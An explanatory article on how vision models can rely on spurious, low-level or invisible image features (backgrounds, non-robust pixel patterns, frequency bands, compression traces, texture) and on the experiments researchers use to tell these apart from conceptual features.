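# Spurious and conceptual image features in vision models, and how to tell which a model relies on

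## Spurious, low-level and conceptual features

A vision model is a computer program, nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label, a description or some other answer. It can reach the right answer in more than one way. Suppose two models both label a photograph "cow". One responds to the animal's shape. The other responds to the pasture behind it, because most cows in its training photographs stood on grass. You can't tell the models apart by this label, but only the first would still be right about a photograph of a cow at the seaside.

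The cow at the seaside is a real case from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows the labels a commercial service returned for three photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the labels included "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third cow, also by the water, they included "mammal" but not "cow". Networks can also make the opposite error. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note that a network may label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. They use the term "shortcut" for a rule that scores well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats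 reliance on such rules as a cause of current models reporting objects that are not in the picture.

### What the terms mean

A feature is any property of an image that a model's answer could depend on. A *conceptual feature* concerns what the image depicts (the kind of object, its parts, the relations between things), and people would use it to describe the picture. A *low-level feature* can be computed from the pixel values without regard to what they depict, such as brightness, contrast, local texture or the amount of fine detail. A *spurious feature* predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of what makes the answer right. A *non-human-like feature* is one that people would not use for the task, often because they cannot see it.

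The distinctions between spurious, low-level and conceptual features cut across each other. Grass is spurious as a sign of a cow, but it is not low-level, since it is a depicted thing that anyone describing the photograph might mention. The texture of a cow's hide is low-level, since a small patch of pixels is enough to compute it, but it is part of how cows look and carries real information about the animal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes fine pixel patterns that are highly predictive in standard datasets, easily disturbed, and incomprehensible to people. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) combine several of these distinctions when they write of "non-human-like spurious image features (e.g., pixel intensities)". Pixel intensities may well be non-human-like,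 spurious and low-level all at once, but grass is only spurious, since people use context too. As Geirhos and colleagues note, people recognise an object faster in its expected surroundings, though they suffer much less than networks do when the surroundings are missing.

Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. The background is spurious when the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They also ran the reverse task of naming the background, for which the bird is spurious even though the images are the same.

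Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in that sense but still a decent basis for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean by the term. Only 12 papers relied on causality. Another 126 called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data, 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, 80 because it could do harm, and 53 because a human would not use it, with some papers counted more than once. The definition given above is closest to the irrelevance reading and has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to decide what the task is. In ImageNet, a standard collection of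 labelled photographs, a photograph of an angler holding up a tench has the single label "tench", and the angler is irrelevant only because of that choice of label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is also no universally accepted formal definition, and proposes one.

### From pixels to an embedding

A colour photograph is stored as a grid of numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers. The *vision encoder* is the part of a model that turns this grid into a much shorter list, the *embedding*, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, combines the products and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the embedding serves the task. The usual way to compare two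 images is to take the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Most image encoders are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A *convolutional network* slides small filters over the image, so its early layers detect local patterns and respond to a given pattern in the same way wherever it occurs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *vision transformer*, which cuts the image into squares, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 squares. The model converts each square into a vector, adds information about its position, and at every layer updates each vector using information from all the others. An extra vector, which belongs to no square, collects information across the layers and becomes the embedding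 of the whole image. Convolutional networks are built to relate neighbouring pixels, whereas transformers have to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Neither design has a built-in way to distinguish an animal from its background.

What the embedding retains therefore depends heavily on the training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. For each batch of *N* images and their *N* captions, training adjusts an image encoder and a text encoder so that the cosine similarity between their embeddings rises for the *N* true pairs and falls for the *N*² − *N* false ones. This puts images and text in a shared space, where a photograph can be classified by finding the label whose text embedding is nearest. If captions about cows mostly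 accompany pictures of pasture, the presence of grass also helps match those images to their captions.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained the image encoder *DINOv2* on 142 million pictures without captions, in part by having one network match the output of another that saw a different crop of the same picture. They argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so an encoder trained on them may lose pixel-level information. Leaving out text makes DINOv2's features richer, but a model built on the encoder will not necessarily use the conceptual ones. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) followed the same approach with its successor, *DINOv3*, which has 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

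A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and either matches the two, as CLIP does, or answers in text. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes the usual architecture of models that answer in text: an image encoder, a lightweight adapter that converts image embeddings into a form the language model can use, and a language model that writes the answer.

*Data augmentation* means altering training images at random while keeping their labels, so that the network learns to ignore the changes. Beery and colleagues used random crops, mirror images and colour distortion when they trained a classifier on images from automatic wildlife cameras. None of these operations places an animal against a new background. The classifier mislabelled 19% of images from camera sites it had seen in training and 41% from new sites. The background probably doesn't explain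 the whole gap, because when they cropped the images to the animal, the error still more than doubled, from 8% at familiar sites to just under 20% at new ones. Lighting also differs between sites.

### The referential game and grounded communication

The choice between conceptual and other features also arises when models have to invent their own signals. In a *referential game*, a sender is given a target image and sends a message, which a receiver uses to pick the target from several images. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied about the simplest version possible, taken from earlier work by Lazaridou and colleagues. The sender and receiver, both small neural networks, get the same two images, always of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender is told which image is the target and sends one symbol from a fixed set, which has 100 symbols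 in the main experiments. The receiver gets the symbol and the two images in random order, and picks an image. If it picks the target, both agents receive a reward of 1. The symbols mean nothing at first, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely.

The *chance level* of a test is the score expected from blind guessing. Here it is 50%, so an accuracy of 60% over many rounds shows that some information is reaching the receiver, but not which information. The reward depends only on the receiver's choice, so a symbol that works like "beaver" and one that works like "the brighter of the two" are equally good if both single out the target. Agents trained in this game later succeeded even with pairs of random noise, which depicts nothing.

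*Grounded communication* uses symbols that stand for things or properties in the perceived world that the parties share. A code for pixel brightness is grounded at most in the photograph, and hardly in the animals it shows. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give two reasons why grounding matters. First, simulations of this kind are meant to help explain how human language arose, but researchers can't work out what the agents are communicating about unless the agents' representations are tied to the content of the images. Second, other researchers have proposed using such games to fine-tune language models, and if the representations drifted away from image content, machines and people would lose their common ground.

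### Encoded, used, and used by people

People who say a model "sees" a feature often conflate three questions: whether the embedding encodes the feature, whether the model's output depends on it, and whether humans would rely on it for the same task.

The standard way to check whether an embedding encodes a feature is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read the feature off the embedding. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models, describes a successful probe as "no evidence for or against the actual use" of the information. It proposes deleting the information from the internal representation and checking whether the model's predictions change. Researchers can also transplant the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes taking the relevant component from one input's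 representation, inserting it while the model processes another input, and checking whether the output shifts accordingly. The survey also notes that deletion assumes one can remove a single property cleanly. If deletion also removes other information, a changed output is weaker evidence that the model uses the property.

*Reliance* is how far a model's output depends on a feature, as shown by changing or removing that feature. A model can encode one feature well and still rely too heavily on another, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed in their Waterbirds experiments. They trained a convolutional network on images in which bird and background agreed 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, was 73.8%. When they tested the same network with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, this rose to 93.7%, close to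 the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. When bird and background agreed in every training image, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. The network had encoded the birds well, but its final layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of images where the correlation did not hold, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

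This network had already learned about birds from ImageNet before it was trained on Waterbirds, which probably affected the result. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in smaller networks without pretraining, on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the garment perfectly in training, the network scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched images, but a probe could still recover the garment from its internal features with high accuracy. However, according to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the intended feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the spurious one, and otherwise it can leave the network with worse features than it started with.

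A vision-language model can also lose visual information between its image encoder and the text it produces. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that failures to recognise basic shapes may arise in the language model even when the image encoder represents the shapes adequately. A wrong answer about a picture is therefore poor evidence that the encoder failed to represent the relevant feature.

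Which encoded features a model uses depends only partly on how well they predict the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a network can extract it, and measures how often networks use an easily extracted feature over a more reliable one. Grass, a large area of uniform green, is presumably easier to extract than the outline of a cow seen from an odd angle.

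Finding out whether people use a feature requires evidence from people, which probing a model can't provide. A feature that people don't use may still be a good one for a model to use. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine one may want a model to do better than humans, and this could well mean using signs that doctors overlook. They also describe a network that judged pneumonia partly from a metal token that marked the hospital on the X-ray. The token was a bad feature to use because it has nothing to do with lungs.

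### What accuracy leaves open

A test set might contain 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of other animals, with 95% of the cows and 5% of the other animals standing on grass. A classifier that identifies cows perfectly by shape scores 100%. A classifier that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass scores 95%, because it gets 475 of the cows and 475 of the other animals right. Many people would take the second classifier for a good cow detector with minor flaws.

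If we edit the 950 photographs in which animal and background follow the usual pattern, moving the cows off the grass and the other animals onto it, the shape classifier still scores 100% on them, but the grass classifier scores 0%. The gap between the two classifiers grows from five points to 100.

The five-point gap depends on the shape classifier being perfect. Real shape classifiers make mistakes, and one that misjudged 5% of the animals regardless of background would score 95%, the same as the grass classifier. If every cow in the test set stood on grass and no other animal did, the grass classifier would score 100% and outperform it. So ordinary accuracy, measured on images from the same source as the training data, cannot show which feature a model uses. Someone who knows the background of each photograph can learn more by scoring the 50 exceptions separately, since the grass classifier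 fails all of them. With so few images, though, the estimate for a model that mixes both cues will be rough.

Testing a model on changed images can reveal its reliance on a feature only if the change disturbs that feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. When the shapes were moved to new corners, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using location. A network that counted white pixels would still have classified every image correctly, just as one that used shape would.

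A drop in accuracy can also be misleading evidence that a model relies on the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) re-examined a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy and a hard set by CLIP's accuracy. The benchmark assumes that unusual backgrounds make the hard photographs difficult. They blocked out groups of image regions one at a time to see which ones drove each answer. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the share of errors they could trace to the background was nearly the same in both, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, as when it labelled a jaguar a cheetah based on the animal itself. CLIP also classified a water ouzel correctly, but it did so by relying on the water.

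## Pixel patterns that models can use and people cannot see

Besides visible features such as water and grass, networks can classify images by pixel patterns that people do not notice or cannot make sense of. Swapping the background may not remove these patterns, so researchers have looked for them by methods such as building images from noise, deleting most of the pixels and making changes too small to see.

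### Fooling images and overinterpretation

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images from random pixels. They repeatedly changed some pixels at random and kept the new image whenever the network gave it a higher confidence for some class than it had given any earlier image. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but people could not recognise most of the results.

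Unrecognisable images resembling television static, evolved over 200 generations, reached a median confidence of 99.99% on a small network for handwritten digits. On an ImageNet network, the median was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although the static reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. A second method computed each pixel's colour from its position with an evolving formula, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. It raised the ImageNet median to 88.11%, but many of these patterned images contained features of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

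Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, and natural photographs fill only a small part of it. An image can lie deep inside the region assigned to lions and still be far from every photograph of a lion. If so, fooling images mostly show how a network extends its rules to images unlike its training data, and are weak evidence about how it recognises real lions. Adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class cut the median confidence for new patterned images to 11.7% on ImageNet, but the digit network was still easy to fool after 15 rounds of such retraining.

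Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, worked only with pixels from real photographs. They use "overinterpretation" to mean that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. Many of their tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. They repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose loss lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the image remained, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels.

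One network scored 95.2% on full images and 94.8% when only a selected 5% of the pixels remained. With a random 5% instead, it scored 10.1%, which is chance. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced images averaged 19.2%, compared with roughly 94% for people on full CIFAR-10 images.

Networks trained from scratch on the reduced images did almost as well, with 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues conclude that the leftover pixels hold real statistical patterns. But this accuracy probably overstates how much the pixels themselves reveal about the class. A network that had processed the whole image chose which pixels to keep, so their positions may encode its prediction, which a new network could learn to decode. Randomly chosen pixels cannot encode a prediction this way, and networks trained on random 5% subsets of pixels still scored 51.3%,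 about five times chance.

The selected pixels were also specific to the network. A second network with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, correctly classified only 25.8% of the images reduced to the pixels selected for the first. Apparently many different sets of pixels are sufficient, and none of them necessarily decides the answer when the network sees the whole image. On ImageNet, an average of 9.1% of the image was enough to keep confidence at 90%. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels followed the plate and the table, so the network was using visible background in that case.

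### Robust and non-robust features

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations work by changing real patterns in the data, which also help networks classify normal images. Many researchers had thought these errors were quirks of the networks.

Their definitions assume two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* > 0, if

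E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*,

where E is the average over the data. In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is *γ*-robustly useful, for some *γ* > 0, if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst permitted change *δ* to every image:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*.

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition, with *ρ* clearly above zero, but does not meet the second for any *γ* ≥ 0. These definitions relate to human sight only through the choice of permitted changes, which are too small for people to see.

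A made-up example shows how a pattern can be invisible but useful. Suppose the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image run from 0 to 1 and vary at random by about 0.1, independently of each other. In images of one class, a fixed half of the values are raised by 0.005 and the other half are lowered by 0.005. Images of the other class have the reverse pattern. Nobody would see this, since 0.005 is little more than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. But a classifier that adds the values in the first half and subtracts those in the second gets a total of about 15 for one class and −15 for the other, with random variation of about 5.5, and is right 99.7% of the time. An adversary who may change each value by 0.01 can reverse the pattern, and accuracy falls to 0.3%. Real pixels are not independent, so real patterns are less tidy.

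Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions centred on *μ* and −*μ*. The best classifier labels an image *x* by the sign of *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*μ*, where the matrix Σ describes how much the images vary in each direction. Its inverse gives great weight to directions in which images hardly vary, so a small step in such a direction can change the predicted class. Training against an adversary makes the classifier less sensitive to these steps by blending Σ with a matrix that weights all directions equally.

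Their main experiment tested whether a network can learn to classify normal images from non-robust features alone. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For every training image, they then picked a new class at random and adjusted the pixels, in 100 small steps, to make the network choose that class. They capped the straight-line distance between the old and new lists of pixel values at 0.5, a typical change of about two brightness steps per value. They labelled each altered image with its new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

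The new network classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. On a set of nine animal groups from ImageNet, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% with normal training.

A harder version of the experiment replaced the random choice with a fixed rule, so that every image of one class received the label of the next class on the list. The visible content then predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that learned this connection would misclassify normal test images. Accuracies on those images were 43.7% and 64.4%, so the networks had learned a good deal from the invisible changes even though the visible content offered another way to fit the training labels.

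The experimenters trained these networks on altered images, so the scores show that the information exists and that a network can learn from it, but not how much a normally trained network uses it. Ilyas and colleagues provide some evidence of that use. Attacks of the same size cut a normally trained network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.25% to zero. They also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on normal images and 21.85% under attack, so some of the weakness comes from the data. However, an attack may push a pattern further than it ever varies among natural images. It would then show that the pattern can override the visible content, but not that the pattern usually decides the answer.

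### Are they real features?

Small changes to an image can slightly alter its visible features, so the new labels in the random version of the experiment may have been weakly correlated with those features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that a network could gain only a little accuracy from this correlation. The objection does not apply to the fixed-rule version, because a network that relied on visible features there would predict the wrong class.

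Some adversarial examples do not depend on a useful pattern. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that no network could use to learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of network weights. A successful attack therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned an invisible feature of the data.

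The patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, a pattern could be easy to disturb and still depict part of the animal, so a non-robust feature would not necessarily be spurious.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under different kinds of training, and tested this on images rebuilt to contain only the features of a normally trained classifier. (These images come from another of Ilyas and colleagues' datasets, not the relabelled one.) They trained models with labels and with three methods that need none: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden parts, and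 removing added noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy from the rebuilt images by the accuracy from normal ones. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This weakens the claim that these features capture something general about the images, but a classifier trained with labels can still use them. Patterns found in one such classifier may therefore not matter in CLIP or DINOv2, which are trained differently.

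Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. They used one type of convolutional network, images of 32 by 32 pixels, and changes of at most 4/255 to each pixel value. Networks trained on the relabelled images scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

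They also trained networks to keep their answers steady when an image changes slightly, which discourages the use of non-robust features. The table compares these networks with normally trained ones on two of the five datasets. The altered images had changes such as blur, noise, contrast shifts and JPEG compression.

| Images | Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
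| Tissue slides | Normal | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Steady under tiny changes | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Normal | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Steady under tiny changes | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The losses on normal images suggest that normally trained networks use these features in everyday classification. How much they use them is uncertain, because the special training may also make it harder to learn other features. For the chest X-rays, the special training brought no advantage on altered images. Mouton and colleagues did not test vision transformers, larger images or data from other hospitals.

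### Frequency shortcuts

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image, as shading does, while high-frequency patterns carry sharp edges and fine detail. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) removed high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images. The filtering was mild enough that the objects remained recognisable in the examples they show, though they did not measure how well people could recognise them.

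Jo and Bengio trained a 200-layer network on normal images. Its error rate was 5.2% on normal test images, 23.4% on images without high frequencies, and 11.3% on images with a random tenth of their frequencies deleted. A network trained on images without high frequencies had an error rate of only 7.1% on images of that kind and 6.4% on normal ones. So the lower frequencies contained nearly all the information needed, but the normally trained network also depended on fine detail. Training on all three versions together reduced the error rate on images without high frequencies to 7.3%. Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network any concepts, since it might still make more errors on images filtered in some other way.

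Nine years later, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found networks depending on low frequencies instead. They studied images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces. This dependence is surprising because networks trained on ImageNet tend to favour texture over shape, which suggests that fine detail would dominate here too. When they removed the lowest frequencies from both training and test images and trained new networks, accuracy rose by up to 10%. The filtered images held less information, so the original networks must have been using low frequencies in place of better evidence. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%.

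To see what a normally trained network used, Şirin and colleagues removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time from the test images. Removing the lowest band cut accuracy on ground surfaces by 28%, and by 47% when the images were only 56 by 56 pixels. Artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, cut accuracy on the texture datasets by as much as 70%. Training without the lowest frequencies recovered up to 40%. Unlike adversarial changes, the shading and haze behind this shortcut are visible, but a person would not use them to tell gravel from leaves.

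They also tested large pretrained encoders on the ground surfaces, training only a final layer on top of each fixed encoder. Removing the lowest frequencies improved DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5%, and by up to 4% on corrupted images. DINOv3 was stable at first and then declined. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply, and each of its four lowest bands accounted for between 8% and 15% of accuracy. Two encoders built for tissue slides differed in a similar way. The vision-only Hibou-L held steady at first, while the vision-language CONCH dropped sharply. CONCH's accuracy of 0.82 was below the 0.84 of a much smaller network trained from scratch. Removing the low frequencies raised the smaller network's accuracy to 0.88.

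Şirin and colleagues describe CLIP as heavily biased towards low frequencies. They count such a bias as a shortcut only if removing low frequencies improves accuracy, but removing them made CLIP less accurate. Part of the drop may come from giving a fixed encoder unfamiliar input, since CLIP's original training images would have had their low frequencies intact. Şirin and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from CLIP's captions and its lack of heavy data augmentation, but this experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

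### Camera and compression traces

A digital photograph also carries traces of the camera that took it and the software that saved it. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) looked for these traces in 47 encoders. Some had learned from ImageNet labels, some from images alone (including DINOv2), and some from images with text (including CLIP and SigLIP).

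Researchers processed ImageNet photographs with six levels of JPEG compression, three amounts of sharpening, three amounts of resizing and four methods of interpolation (calculating new pixel values during resizing). They then trained a probe to predict each setting from the images' embeddings. With the best vision-language encoders, the probe was more than 80% accurate for compression, sharpening and resizing, compared with 17% to 33% for guessing. Encoders trained on images alone generally retained the least information about these settings. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, though accuracy with the best encoders was still well above chance.

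Camera traces are harder to isolate, because people may photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore hid 95% of each photograph, enough to stop the encoders from recognising the subject, and used different photographers for the training and test data. A probe could still identify which of nine companies made the camera more than 20% of the time from every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% of the time from some, compared with 11% by guessing.

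To test whether camera traces also affect results, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder had to match a photograph to its partner from the other type of camera. All 47 encoders did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the photograph to be matched. One encoder's success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85%, although the subjects were the same in both conditions.

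Compression could also interfere with classification. For ImageNet, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of the ten training images with the nearest embeddings. In one arrangement, training images of the correct class shared the test image's compression level and all others had a different one. In another, the wrong classes shared it instead. These arrangements changed the accuracy of some encoders considerably. JPEG compression had the largest effect, and interpolation mostly had very little. Vision-language encoders were again the most sensitive, and self-supervised encoders, which are trained on images alone, were the least. The difference may come from the heavy random changes to colour and geometry in self-supervised training. When the researchers added such changes to the training of a vision-language model, its embeddings retained less information about how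 images had been processed.

Both arrangements are artificial, since the researchers built a separate training set for each test image so that compression correlated with class. They also assigned compression levels at random, which is closer to an ordinary mixed collection of photographs. Accuracy was then typically only slightly lower than when every image had the same compression. The embeddings still encoded compression, but compression no longer favoured any class and had little effect on the answers.

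## Tests of shape against texture

Unlike compression traces, texture is visible to people. It is the fine repeating pattern of fur, feathers or brick. A network that labels a photograph "cat" may be responding to the fur, the animal's outline, or both. The two nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs, so researchers have to separate them, either by making images in which they indicate different labels or by removing one of them.

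### The cue-conflict test

Many researchers had long assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this against the idea that local texture matters more. They had some reason to doubt the assumption, because a network limited to 9-by-9-pixel squares, with no information about how the squares fit together, still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

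Researchers first tried removing texture altogether. Networks recognised black silhouettes and edge drawings much less well than people did. But these images look little like the photographs the networks had trained on, so unfamiliarity alone could explain the gap. For the *cue-conflict test*, the researchers therefore made hybrid images that keep the general look of natural pictures but combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant.

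The hybrids are made by style transfer, a method that itself uses a convolutional network. The method records where the network's filters respond in a photograph of an object, which captures the layout. It also records which filters tend to respond together in a picture of a texture, regardless of position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the image matches both records.

Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, drawn from 16 categories. For manufactured things, the "texture" was often many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. All four networks tested classified every source image correctly. The researchers then combined the shape from one image with the texture from another, making five hybrids for each pairing of categories. This gave 1,280 images, but they did not count the 80 whose shape and texture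 came from the same category. Ten people saw each hybrid for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

If *S* is the number of answers that match the shape and *T* the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, which dated from 2012 to 2015, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Another ten people, told to ignore shape and go by texture, still leaned substantially towards shape.

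Training on different images can change a network's bias toward texture without changing its design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%.

### Answers that the ratio ignores

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose two models each classify 1,200 hybrids:

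| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 300 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 240 | 60 | 900 | 80% |

Model B has the higher shape bias, although it recognised the shape in only 20% of the images, compared with 75% for model A. A model's shape bias can also rise without the model getting better at recognising shapes. A model that gives 300 shape answers and 600 texture answers has a shape bias of 33%. If training then damages its use of texture, so that it gives 300 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 800 wrong ones, its shape bias rises to 75%.

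Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the hybrids seemed hard for both people and networks. They plotted the shape bias alongside the share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture. A shape-bias score is hard to interpret without that share.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the test's design. First, the hybrids do not isolate texture, because the texture picture also contributes its colours and pieces of its outlines. A boat with "chair texture" therefore contains recognisable bits of chair. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from the whole image, so they receive more evidence for the texture class. Third, the human participants answered by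 clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged anyone who was unsure towards shape.

A control experiment in the original work supports the complaint about the background. Geirhos and colleagues cut textures into silhouettes and left the rest of the picture white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images.

Burgert and colleagues proposed suppressing one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measuring how much accuracy a model keeps. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

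The experiment used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories, mostly those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people each saw one version of every picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose from a list of words instead of icons, with "not clear" as an extra option. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
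|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed and 83% when the global shape was disrupted, but only 28% when the local shape was disrupted. This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network relies on texture, because the small tiles used to disrupt local shape still contain textures such as fur. A network that needed only texture should have been about as accurate as before.

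Newer training raised the figure for local shape to 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional design, reached 65%. CLIP came within a point of the human figure. But some recent small networks did no better than the old one. EfficientNet kept 24% and MobileNetV3 kept 22%.

The columns are not quite comparable, because the filter and the shuffling differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape each operation leaves by comparing fine detail and edges before and after. At nearly the same settings, the filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the small tiles left only 18% of the shape. A network might lose more accuracy if the filter removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffling removes shape. A stronger blur left 35% of the texture but also removed a third of the shape.

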